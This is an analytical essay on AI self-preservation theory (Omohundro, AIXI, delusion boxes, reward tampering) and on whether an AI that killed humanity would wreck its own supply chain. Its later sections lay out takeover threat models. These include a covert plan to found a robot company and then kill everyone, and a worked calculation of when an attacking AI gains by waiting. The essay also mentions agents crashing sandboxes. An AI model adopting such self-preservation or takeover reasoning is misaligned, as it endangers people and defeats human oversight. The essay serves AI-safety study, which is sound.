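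He and colleagues describe several substitutes for human answer keys. A computer can run a program against tests, and a proof checker can verify in seconds a proof that took years to find. The system Absolute Zero learns to code without human-written problems or solutions, because it gets the correct results by running the code. He and colleagues argue that rewards based on such checks can keep improving a model for longer than majority votes, because a compiler's checks do not become less reliable as the model changes.

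In one experiment, models combined given numbers to reach a target and then checked their own solutions, which is much easier than finding them. The checks became less accurate around step 200, as the model began to exploit them, but then recovered while true performance kept rising. A version that people had already trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60 percent to more than 80 percent. The checks were less reliable without that earlier training, so self-checking still depended on human data.

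Automatic checks also need maintenance. Zarov and colleagues, for example, made hundreds of fixes to their training environments. People still choose the tasks, write many of the tests and notice when a high score is wrong. Other methods reward a model for predicting ordinary text. These methods need no answer keys, but they still depend on text that people wrote.

These substitutes work best where a computer can check whether an answer is right. They have reduced the need for human solutions in mathematics and programming, but to learn what side effects a new drug has, someone still has to ask patients and record what they say.

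## Whether an ideal reward-maximizing agent would preserve itself

The AI systems that crashed their sandboxes or spoiled their training data were imperfect optimizers, and better planning might have prevented some of the damage. Theorists have asked what an ideal planner would do, and the best-known argument is that it would protect itself.

### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". One of them is self-protection, and the argument for it has five steps:

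1. An AI system has a goal that it can serve better by acting in the future.
2. It can act in the future only if its hardware, software and power supply keep working.
3. Losing any of these would therefore leave its goal less well served.
4. A capable planner chooses the actions that it expects to serve its goal best.
5. Such a planner will therefore protect what it runs on, unless the protection costs more than it gains.

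Omohundro's example is a chess robot. If being switched off means playing no more chess, then, as *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) puts it, "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". The robot would do this without fearing death or being told to survive. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro says the robot would also try to copy itself to other machines and acquire resources.

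The argument holds only if the agent has a long horizon. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 0.4 per round for as long as its computer works, or a reward of 1 immediately by an action that then destroys the computer. With a discount factor γ, the steady reward is worth 0.4/(1 − γ), which is more than 1 only if γ is above 0.6. An agent with a lower discount factor destroys the computer even though it knows what will happen.

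The agent also needs a correct model of what it depends on. An agent that doesn't know which process keeps its sandbox running has no reason to spare that process.

Finally, an agent has reason to preserve itself only if stopping would not satisfy its goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible. Switching itself off might be an excellent way to do that.

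### Death as missing probability

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that learns to maximize reward in any computable environment. AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations and rewards, gives simpler programs more weight, updates the weights as evidence comes in, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly. It is useful here because it has unlimited computing power, so if it fails to protect itself, slow or careless thinking is not the reason.

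Some of the programs AIXI considers stop producing output at some point. The probabilities that such a program gives to the possible next observations can then add up to less than 1. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

L = 1 − Σ ν(e | h, a).

Here h is the history so far, a is the agent's action, and ν(e | h, a) is the probability of the next observation e, which includes a reward. The sum runs over all possible observations. If a program gives one observation a probability of 70 percent, another 20 percent and all others zero, the agent has a 10 percent chance of dying.

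A dead agent observes nothing, so the missing probability adds nothing to its expected reward. Martin and colleagues prove that the agent therefore acts exactly as if death were a permanent state with a reward of zero. Whether zero is good or bad depends on the rewards the agent would get by staying alive. Suppose an agent has ten rounds left and can either continue, which earns 0.6 a round, or end its existence now. The table shows what happens when an engineer subtracts 1 from every reward.

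| Scale of rewards | Total if it continues | Total if it dies now | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 | 0 | Continue |
| −1 to 0 | 10 × (−0.4) = −4 | 0 | Die |
| −1 to 0, with death also scored −1 a round | −4 | −10 | Continue |

Subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan loses the same amount. Here, a plan that ends in death contains fewer rewards, so it loses less. In the last row, death has an explicit reward that shifts with the others, which restores the original choice.

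Martin and colleagues prove the general result for an agent that already knows its environment. If no reward is negative, the agent avoids any action that is certain to kill it immediately, as long as a better action is available. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever it can. If rewards can be positive or negative, the choice depends on how much reward the agent expects. In the example, the agent continues when subtracting 0.5 leaves it 0.1 a round, and stops when subtracting 0.7 leaves it −0.1 a round.

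However, non-negative rewards don't guarantee self-preservation, because the theorem covers only certain and immediate death. An impatient agent may still choose an action that gives it a reward of 1 now but destroys its computer one round later.

Negative rewards are common in practice. Engineers often give an agent a small penalty for each step so that it finishes sooner. If the agent can't finish the task, crashing may minimize its total penalty. A trading agent that is losing money could have the same incentive to crash its sandbox, as in the earlier example.

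Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using this effect as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would have an incentive to destroy itself once it became competent enough, before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. A suicidal agent may have no reason to care what else it destroys. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such an agent is itself a hazard and that designers would have to give it a relatively safe way to die.

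### An agent that concludes it cannot die

AIXI has to learn about its environment from what it observes, but it can never observe its own death. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it equally likely to be in either of two worlds, which are identical except that one is safe and the other gives it a 10 percent chance of dying each round. Each time the agent survives a round, it multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9.

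| Rounds survived | Probability it gives to the risky world | Its estimate of the chance of dying next round | Share of agents in the risky world that last this long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6% | 35% |
| 20 | 11% | 1.1% | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 0.05% | 0.5% |

An agent that has survived 50 rounds in the risky world is nearly certain that it is safe, although it still has a 10 percent chance of dying in the next round. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying also falls towards zero, whatever the true chance is. This happens because for every risky world AIXI considers, it also considers a version that produces the same observations but never kills it. Each round AIXI survives is evidence for the safe version, which only its death could disprove.

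The agent's reasoning is sound. If half of all agents really lived in safe worlds, nearly all of those that lasted 50 rounds would be in safe worlds. Biologists have a similar problem when they estimate how often species ruin themselves from the species that remain.

AIXI does not necessarily conclude that it would survive every danger. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay where it is, which is safe, or jump off a cliff, which is fatal. If it never jumps, it never gets evidence that jumping is safe, so it can keep expecting a jump to kill it. An agent becomes overconfident by taking risks and surviving them. The same effect could weaken the proposed safety device, since a suicidal agent that survived several attempts would grow more confident that its method doesn't work.

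### The anvil problem

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can change the player. AIXI likewise plans as though nothing in its environment could alter how it chooses actions. But a real system runs on a computer that can be smashed, and critics worry that a real version of AIXI would see no reason to keep an anvil from falling on its own hardware. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei acts on his world from outside, as AIXI does, while Emmy is made of the same pieces as her world and has to reason about herself as part of it.

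More evidence cannot fully correct AIXI's picture of itself. AIXI considers only worlds that a program can simulate or approximate in a certain way, and AIXI itself is too hard to compute to appear in any of them. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that, for the same reason, AIXI does not consider worlds that contain a second AIXI.

But AIXI could still be careful with anvils. As the cliff example shows, it can consider a world in which its observations stop after a particular action. It cannot represent that they stop because the anvil destroys the machine that chooses its actions. It can learn to protect a camera because it can still notice the difference after the camera breaks. It can't learn this way from the destruction of its own computer, so it would have to infer that danger from other evidence.

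Hutter, who invented AIXI, has suggested training it to be careful. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that AIXI can't be punished after it has smashed itself. Hutter's answer is that a person could watch the agent and lower its reward a little when it starts to lift an anvil that could crush it, or raise the reward as it backs away from a volcano. This could work for dangers that the trainer recognizes in time, but it depends on the agent extending the lesson to dangers it has never met, such as a software update that disables it.

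Other repairs change the model itself. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute added a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers certain questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The agent can then consider worlds containing agents as powerful as itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent, partly because a program can approximate such an oracle ever more closely. Its main limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power and so gains nothing from a faster computer. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much a real system would value its hardware.

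Self-AIXI, another variant, is uncertain about its environment and its own future behaviour, and learns about both. It works only if the behaviours it considers include an optimal one. Orseau and Ring propose an even more radical model, in which the agent is only a pattern of bits inside the computer that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

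Wyeth and Hutter study a simpler change, in which AIXI predicts its actions and observations together as one sequence. They consider an environment that repeats each action back to the agent. Some sequences of actions prevent the agent from reliably learning even this rule, though nobody knows whether it would ever choose them itself. Rescaling the agent's predictions so that they add up to 1, a standard adjustment, lets it learn any environment that involves no chance. These theorems are about what the agent can predict, so they do not establish that it would protect its computer.

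### Agents that control their own reward

Hutter's careful trainer creates another problem, because the agent would get more reward if it controlled the reward button itself. Omohundro illustrates this with laboratory rats that had wires in their pleasure centres, and that pressed a lever to stimulate themselves and refused food. An AI that behaved like this might neglect the hardware it needs. Omohundro thinks the danger depends on how designers write the goal. A robot whose goal is to raise the number in its register of games won could change the number directly, but it would have no reason to do so if its goal were to win games.

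Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, analysed this kind of cheating with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. A reward-maximizing agent can use the box to set its reward to 1, the maximum, at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), since 1 is the most the agent can earn if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. For example, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box if it is more than two thirds sure that the box exists.

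Ring and Orseau then made the agents mortal by letting the environment rewrite their code. They compared four kinds of agent.

| What the agent maximizes | Does it use the box? | How it maintains itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | Acts like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code unchanged |
| Reaching a goal, judged by what it observes | Yes, unless it pursues the goal in the real world | May look for a safe place first, then use the box |
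| Correct predictions of its observations | Yes | Needs to survive, but blinds itself to danger by making its observations predictable |
| Knowledge of its environment | Not consistently | Protects its code so that it can keep learning |

The reward-maximizing agent differs from the rats because it has to alter only its reward, so it can still see the rest of the world and respond to threats. The agent that maximizes correct predictions is closer to self-undermining, since every surprising fact it allows itself to observe lowers its score, including facts it needs to survive. Ring and Orseau consider the knowledge-seeking agent the most suitable design for a general AI because it has a reason to keep observing the real world, though this does not make it safe for people.

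The conclusion about the reward-maximizing agent rests on a special case in which the environment can replace the agent's program only with a "simpleton" that always sets the reward to zero. The agent then receives the full reward only if it remains unchanged, so maximizing reward and surviving are the same task. If another program would also set the reward to 1, the agent could lose its original code without losing any reward.

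Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, doubt that designers can easily keep an agent focused on the world when it has to learn its goal from rewards. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number from 0 to 1. The agent reads the number through a camera and receives it as reward. Its experience fits both the theory that reward depends on the box and the theory that reward depends on what the camera sees. The agent can test these theories by holding a paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the number on the paper, so it will pursue the number the camera sees.

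Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would then never stop working to keep a 1 in front of the camera. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could damage the camera, so the agent could always use more energy to reduce the risk a little further. This agent would preserve itself very thoroughly, and if it could defeat people in a direct contest, it would leave them no energy to live on. Omohundro proposed defining the goal in terms of the real world. That could avoid the problem only if the designers could give the agent this goal directly, since the agent could not learn from rewards alone which of the two theories they meant.

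### How far ahead the agent looks

Whether an agent that controls its reward guards it or neglects it depends mainly on its horizon. Suppose such an agent receives a reward of 1 each year while its camera survives, and the camera has a 1 percent chance of being destroyed each year. Extra energy would reduce this chance to 0.1 percent, but the agent would have to fight people for the energy and might lose the camera in the fight, just after collecting this year's reward. If h is the yearly chance of destruction and γ is the discount factor, the agent's expected discounted reward is 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

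| Discount factor γ (per year) | Expected reward without the energy | Expected reward with the energy | Highest risk of losing the camera that is worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Nothing to gain |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 1.8% |
| 0.9 | 9.17 | 9.91 | 8.3% |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 91.0 | 45% |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 would fight even if it had a 45 percent chance of losing everything, whereas one that cares only about this year would gain nothing by fighting. The agent's strength also matters, because even an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 would take the energy if it were almost certain to win. Moderate impatience is therefore poor protection against an agent as powerful as the one Cohen and Hutter assume.

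Ring and Orseau's reward-maximizing agent and the survival agent it resembles also have a limited horizon: both count rewards only up to m steps ahead. With m = 10, neither has a reason to prevent a power failure 50 steps away until 40 steps have passed. If the repair takes 20 steps, the agent then cannot finish it in time, even if it predicted the failure correctly and wanted at every step to survive the next ten.

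Training may produce agents with very short horizons. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* discusses AI systems that seek high scores in training and evaluation rather than a distant outcome. One type cares only about the reward for its current episode, the stretch of activity that the trainer scores as a unit. Such an agent has no reason to resist a shutdown after the episode, and one copy might report another's misbehaviour if that earned it reward. People can also satisfy it easily, because giving it a high score takes almost no resources. But it also has no reason to keep its hardware working after the episode, and might wreck it near the end to gain a little more reward.

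Redwood Research still expects these agents to become dangerous if they grow powerful enough. An episode of a few actions leaves little time to seize power, but a task such as advancing AI research could last long enough. Once an agent is confident it can overpower people, taking control of its reward may be more reliable than trusting them to provide it, even if its goal is modest. Redwood Research also doubts that an agent this capable would still care only about its current reward.

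The agent's time horizon could lengthen during use. One copy might adopt a long-term goal by chance, or because someone gave it an unusually ambitious task, and pass that goal to other copies through shared memory files. Long-term goals spread more readily this way than the goal of maximizing only the current score, because a copy with a long-term goal has a reason to recruit others.

Training could also favour agents that plan. In *Non-myopia stories*, a commenter suggests that training would produce an agent that just repeats whatever earned reward before. The reply is that an agent that predicts the results of its actions would outperform this one, because an agent that relies on habit has to suffer losses before it changes. This is a good reason to expect planning, but not necessarily planning beyond the end of an episode, where foresight earns no further reward. Cohen and colleagues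 include short horizons among five possible remedies for reward-seizing, but have concerns about all five. Cohen and Hutter suggest that governments could ban AI agents that use extensive computation for long-term planning in environments that include people.

The language models that drained the energy reserve behaved like impatient users, but the experiment could not establish how far ahead they planned. The planning horizon of real systems is therefore uncertain, and it may vary with the prompt and the length of the task.

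### Machines that break

Omohundro's argument barely addresses how hard it is for a machine to keep itself running. Neyer (2022), in *Questions about "Formalizing Instrumental Goals"*, criticizes a mathematical model in which agents nearly always benefit from taking more resources. The model assumes that an agent knows everything about its world, exists separately from its resources and never has to replace worn parts. Neyer argues that each assumption is harmless alone but that together they hide the main danger to the agent, which is breaking down.

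A real machine depends on processors, cooling pumps, power plants and the factories that make spare parts. It has to work out what it needs before it uses anything up, or it could destroy part of its own support system by mistaking it for a free resource. This becomes harder as the agent grows. Neyer concludes that an AI might treat the agents around it gently to avoid killing itself by accident.

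Neyer thinks an agent would not remove the danger by copying itself. If two copies disagree, each may conclude that the other is damaged, and neither can be sure which is right. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) takes a more favourable view of copying. Copies in different places make the loss of any one less serious, though each would usually still protect itself because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

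Commenting on Neyer's essay, Donald Hobson argues that an advanced AI would understand what it needs and would not destroy a power plant before building a better source of energy. He adds that it could eventually rebuild itself from tougher parts with many backups. Hobson also finds it inconsistent for Neyer to treat other agents as so useful that an AI would help them despite their different goals, yet treat an exact copy as too dangerous to make. Richard Ngo likewise expects an AI to trust its copies far more than the rest of the world.

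Hobson is right that an AI capable of planning a takeover would probably know that it needs electricity. Neyer's point is stronger for less obvious needs, such as a factory several steps up the supply chain, and for the period before the AI can make its own parts. Ngo suggests studying that period by asking which capabilities an AI would need to escape the risk of breaking down. Neither Neyer nor Hobson estimates how long that period would last. Neyer assumes that the AI wants to keep running, so the criticism doesn't refute the claim that a far-sighted AI would try to preserve itself. Neyer disputes what the AI would have to do to succeed, including how it would treat the people who maintain it.

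## Whether an AI that killed people would destroy its own supply chain

An AI that needs people to maintain it would endanger itself by killing them. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, makes this argument in *A TAI Which Kills All Humans Might Also Doom Itself* ("TAI" is short for transformative AI). The post responds to a 2022 warning by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that losing a conflict with a very powerful AI could be as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict, and that the AI would lose too if it broke down with nobody left to repair it.

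### Power, chips and unwritten skills

People run the power plants that supply data centres, and they make and install replacement parts for the grid. AI Impacts estimates that the chips in data centres last about five to seven years. Making new ones requires one of the world's most complicated supply chains. Each step depends on a few companies, often on different continents. Much of the necessary skill is held only by engineers who learned it on the job, and other organizations have found it hard to copy.

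Electricity would probably run out long before the chips did, since an unattended grid could fail within days or weeks. An AI with its own solar panels could keep some chips running, but it would have to restart chip production before too many of them failed. If that took 20 years and chips failed at random after an average of six years, only about 4 percent would still work when the first new ones arrived. If the AI kept its chips cool and clean enough to last 30 years on average, 51 percent would still work. It could also collect spare chips from empty homes and offices. So an AI that had prepared its own power supply and enough robots to maintain it might survive the loss of chip factories.

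### Objections to the argument

A capable enough AI might work out how to do all of these jobs itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but argues that the AI could be confident of its skills only after testing them. If it killed everyone first, its future would depend on work it had never done. Robots with hands as good as ours would reduce this risk but not remove it, since most people have such hands and still find some trades hard to learn.

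The AI could practise beforehand, but AI Impacts expects that people would notice. It is much easier to see that an AI is making chips or running a power grid than to find out whether it is lying about its goals. However, noticing helps only if people object. A company that wants cheaper chips may ask an AI to learn these skills, and the AI could then practise them openly.

Instead of replacing skilled workers immediately, the AI might force or persuade them to keep working until it had learned what they know. AI Impacts replies that the AI would need cooperation from people all over the world, which is harder to get than cooperation from a small group it could choose. Ngo, in a comment on Neyer's essay, points out that many rulers have met their need for cheap labour by enslaving people. Neyer doubts that an AI could do this without a single world government, because countries outside its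 control would keep attacking its hardware. But the AI might not need force, since miners and power-plant workers already keep data centres running for wages and would not have to know that an AI was now paying them.

Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that scenarios of a sudden massacre usually assume an AI with long-term goals, which it can pursue only if it survives. An AI without such goals would have less reason to seize the world's resources. AI Impacts concedes that some people kill others and then themselves, so an AI might do the same.

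A commenter on the post complains that it leaves out obvious ways to reduce these problems because it doesn't approach them from the AI's point of view. The AI would not have to copy today's chip industry, which companies have designed to keep costs low. It could, for example, draw circuits with electron beams, which is much slower but needs far simpler machines. The commenter agrees that an AI seeking power would need people for some time, and thinks the interesting question is how long.

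### Waiting until people are replaceable

The main answer to AI Impacts is that a capable AI would foresee the danger and wait until machines could do the work, so dependence on people would delay an attack but not prevent it. Ngo calls Neyer's reasoning a good argument against "suddenly killing humans" but not against gradually automating their jobs. Ngo expects automation to happen anyway as machines become cheaper than workers, and it would also leave people with less power over the future.

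Hobson describes how an AI might speed this up in secret. It could pose as a chief executive who works remotely, set up a small robotics company, and start a colony of self-copying robots somewhere isolated. Once the robots no longer relied on human industry, the AI would want everyone dead. Hobson argues that the robots could take ten times as long as people on every task, because an AI planning on a cosmic timescale would lose little from the delay.

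Neyer thinks people would be hard to replace, since they repair themselves, run on about 90 watts and can do almost any job. Neyer worked on data-centre reliability at Google and found it very hard to get a robot to plug optical cables back in reliably. This is a good reason to expect that replacing people would take a long time, but it does not show that they would be safe once they could be replaced.

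The economic law of comparative advantage does not guarantee that an AI would keep people alive to trade with them. The law shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything, but it compares trading only with not trading, and leaves out the option of taking what the other side owns. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* argues that the law did not save horses from slaughter once cars arrived. Suppose a worker makes goods worth $50 a day to an AI and lives on land and energy that the AI could use to make goods worth $20 a day. The AI is $30 a day better off leaving the worker alone. If better robots could make goods worth $60 a day with the same land and energy, the AI would be $10 a day better off taking the land and energy.

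An AI that had replaced people might also want to stop them from building a rival. Whether it then spared them would depend on whether it valued them for their own sake, as some people still keep horses because they like them.

### Self-sufficient AI

An AI would have to wait until machines could maintain and expand the whole supply chain without human labour. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes this as a milestone to forecast, and defines a population of AI systems as self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every person suddenly died. It would need robots to repair power lines and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and then chips, and build new power plants. It would also have to cope with shortages, geomagnetic storms, and the heat and pollution from its own factories.

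Besides the capability, the AI would need the robots to be in place already. Cotra, who publishes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, considers this a minor obstacle because she expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate their work within a couple of years of being able to. She also cautions that an AI could take control of the world earlier and rely on people for physical work, so it would need to be self-sufficient to kill everyone without endangering itself, but not to seize power.

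A later post on Planned Obsolescence divides the replacement of human workers by machines into three stages. Machines reach "adequacy" when they can produce anything at all without people, "parity" when removing the machines would slow an industry more than removing the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output. Farming has not reached even adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody could work.

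An AI might survive killing everyone even if machines could only barely keep its supply chain running. Suppose chips last six years and factories each year make half as many chips as are already in use. If the AI killed everyone and chip output fell by 95 percent, the factories could still support 0.05 × 0.5 × 6, or 15 percent, of the original number of chips. The AI would shrink accordingly and could then try to grow again. An AI willing to accept this loss could act years before machines matched people's productivity.

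In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a discussion with the journalist Timothy B. Lee in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra says she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

Lee bases his scepticism partly on robots he has reported on. Six years before the interview, he watched small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company behind them has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid prototype that can do everything a person can to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. A robot is of little use if its elbow motor wears out after a week, however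 good its software is.

Cotra thinks the main problem with humanoid robots is their software rather than their bodies. Factories already make thousands or tens of thousands of these robots a year, so better software could quickly make many of them useful. She also thinks a very intelligent AI might do without humanoids by inventing microscopic machines that copy themselves. Lee doubts that even a very intelligent AI could develop such a radically new technology quickly.

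They also disagree about unwritten skills. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies will already have trained AI on many of these skills, because demand for chips makes this profitable, and that future systems will learn the rest by trial and error. Her answer is more convincing for chip factories than for the thousands of less profitable jobs in their supply chain. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile where a robot does 99 percent of the work and somebody still has to be there for the last 1 percent.

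Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. She and Lee both expect an easier milestone before full self-sufficiency, in which an AI does the thinking and directs workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee expects this milestone to come a decade or more earlier, but he thinks society would still need tens of millions of workers at that point.

### What robots could do in November 2026

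AI has become much better at controlling robots since Cotra made her forecast in January 2026. That year, Anthropic reported that frontier models could not control a humanoid without separate software trained for the purpose. By autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could direct a robot arm's exact movements. However, Williams (2026) notes in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* that it paused for seconds at a time to work out its next move.

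Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The robotics company XDOF had it control a two-armed robot in 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that the model succeeded 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of nine models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then attempted it in ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and always fitted a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But all the models together put a dish in the dishwasher rack only five times in 90 attempts, and none ended an attempt with any laundry in the washing machine.

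The best result in a real factory came from robots with more specialized software. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports that humanoids running Google DeepMind's models moved metal brackets from bins to the right containers on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, succeeding 96 percent of the time. DeepMind called this a proof of concept and did not say how many attempts the robots made or how fast they worked.

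Even a 96 percent success rate per step is poor for a long process. If a product needs 50 such steps and each failure ruins it, only 13 percent of products come out right. At 99.9 percent per step, 95 percent do. In many jobs a robot can try again, but it can't after dropping a wafer or shorting a power line, and people fix such mistakes today.

Speed and cost are also obstacles. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the top language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on a test with real robots. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. If progress continued at the pace seen since September, the top model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks within a year, at $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter of them.

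These results favour Cotra's view that software was the main limit, because success on the same tasks doubled in two months. They also weaken Lee's argument about the human sense of touch. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the designer of the robot challenges admits he thought inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force. Robots learned to do both using only cameras and video demonstrations.

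None of the tests measured how long a robot runs before it breaks, how much repairs cost or whether robots can repair one another, which are Lee's other main reasons for doubt. Denain and Rivière also point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that robots are physical objects, so nobody can copy them as easily as software. Lee said that a rapid increase in humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The November results make his forecast of less than 10 percent within 20 years look too low, but they support a date within ten years much less.

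### When an AI would wait

Suppose an AI that attacked people would have a 95 percent chance of defeating them, whether it attacked now or in ten years. If it attacked now and won, it would have only a 63 percent chance of keeping its machines running, so its overall chance of success would be 0.95 × 0.63, or about 60 percent. If it waited ten years, robots could certainly maintain everything, and its overall chance would be 95 percent.

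Waiting has a cost if the AI cares less about later success or might lose its opportunity. Let w be the share of the value that remains after each year of waiting. Waiting ten years is better if

0.95 × w¹⁰ > 0.6,

which means that w must be above about 0.955. The AI therefore waits if impatience and the risk of losing its opportunity together cost it less than about 4.5 percent a year. The table shows some combinations. Acting now is worth 0.60 in every row.

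| Yearly loss from impatience | Yearly risk of shutdown | Yearly risk that a rival AI takes over first | Value of waiting ten years | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.95 | Wait |
| 0% | 3% | 0% | 0.70 | Wait |
| 0% | 3% | 3% | 0.52 | Act now |
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.70 | Wait |
| 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.52 | Act now |
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0.33 | Act now |

A 3 percent yearly risk of shutdown would not make the AI act now, but an additional 3 percent yearly risk from a rival would. Competition between AI developers could therefore bring an attack forward even if each AI would have waited on its own. Frequent replacement of old models could have the same effect. An AI that expects its developer to retire it next year almost certainly cannot wait ten years, unless it expects its successor to share its goals.

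The AI could also wait for less than ten years. If its chance of success rises by 3.5 percentage points a year, an AI that loses 4 percent a year does best to wait seven years. One that loses 5 percent a year does best to wait two years, although waiting ten years would be worse than acting now. If it loses more than about 5.5 percent a year, it does best to act immediately.

People may not survive even if the AI fails. If this AI attacks now, there is a 35 percent chance that it defeats people but then can't keep its machines running, so both sides lose. People have only a 5 percent chance of winning. The AI's dependence gives it a reason to wait, but once it attacks, people's chances are the same as if it were self-sufficient.

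These numbers are invented, and AI Impacts would probably put the chance of success today much lower than 0.6. If it were 0.05, the AI would wait unless it lost more than about 25 percent a year by waiting. An AI might also misjudge its chances. If it wrongly believed it could run a chip factory, it would attack too early.

### An AI that destroys people and then itself

An AI could be capable enough to do great harm but fail to foresee how that harm would affect it. One reader of the AI Impacts post compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. The reader imagined an AI that acts out the part of a villain, disrupts computing, communications and power on a large scale, and later can't reach anyone when it needs maintenance.

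An AI might be able to release a dangerous virus without being able to foresee the effect on itself. It would need to know some biology and have help from a laboratory or a person to release the virus, but it could do that without knowing which technicians, spare parts and fuel deliveries keep its data centre running. Training might reward an AI for biological knowledge long before anything rewarded it for learning about its own supply chain.

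Hobson objects to any plan that relies on AI destroying itself by accident. He grants that a superintelligent AI might have a 0.1 percent chance of doing so, but he finds it absurd that one system after another would make the same mistake when each could see what happened to the ones before it. This is a strong reason not to treat such accidents as a safeguard against highly capable AI, but it does less to rule out a less capable system making the mistake once, which might kill a great many people.

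Whether the AI's failure helps anyone depends on when it happens. If the AI causes a power cut that shuts it down before it releases a virus, its failure protects people, but shutting it down would not stop a virus that is already spreading. An AI whose chips last for years could also continue the attack long after making its own failure inevitable.

An AI that looks no further than its current task could kill people as a side effect, even if it knew that their deaths might destroy its supply chain. A person who wants to cause mass death could also give an AI that goal directly, and the AI would then need no long-term plan of its own.

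Early, overconfident attempts by AIs to become self-sufficient might also do serious damage, even if no AI intended to harm anyone. In another comment on Neyer's essay, Aaro Salosensaari imagines an AI that tries to run a chip factory with an imperfect model of the economy, fails, and damages the economy that both it and people depend on.

### Selection for what machines need

"Substrate-needs convergence" is the claim that selection would drive AI to reshape the world for its own hardware, whatever the AI planned. The argument assumes AI systems that already make their own replacement parts. Their components vary, and every component affects its surroundings. Some of these effects help components of the same kind get built, powered or copied, so those components become more common. Over many rounds, the system shifts towards producing the conditions its hardware needs.

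Human bodies depend on constant chemical reactions at mild temperatures, while hardware is made of materials that hardly react at those temperatures and take great heat and harsh chemicals to manufacture. Proponents conclude that self-sufficient machines would eventually make the Earth uninhabitable for people, even if their designers had given them good goals. By one estimate, this would take less than 500 years.

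One remedy is to have the AI detect and remove components with harmful effects. Proponents reply that no monitoring system can track every effect of a worldwide industry, and that removing the harmful variants it detects leaves the ones it misses. Antibiotics create a similar problem when they kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

But machines can prevent much of the variation that selection needs. A computer can calculate a short code from a program's contents, compare it with the code from the original and delete any copy that differs. With a 256-bit code, a random error would escape notice about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. Proponents accept that this works for single errors in stored data, but argue that it doesn't work for the combined effects of mines, factories and learning programs. These are harder to check, but not necessarily impossible to control. Planning is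 usually much faster than selection, so an AI that foresaw the problem could have time to change its materials, move its factories away from people or stop expanding.

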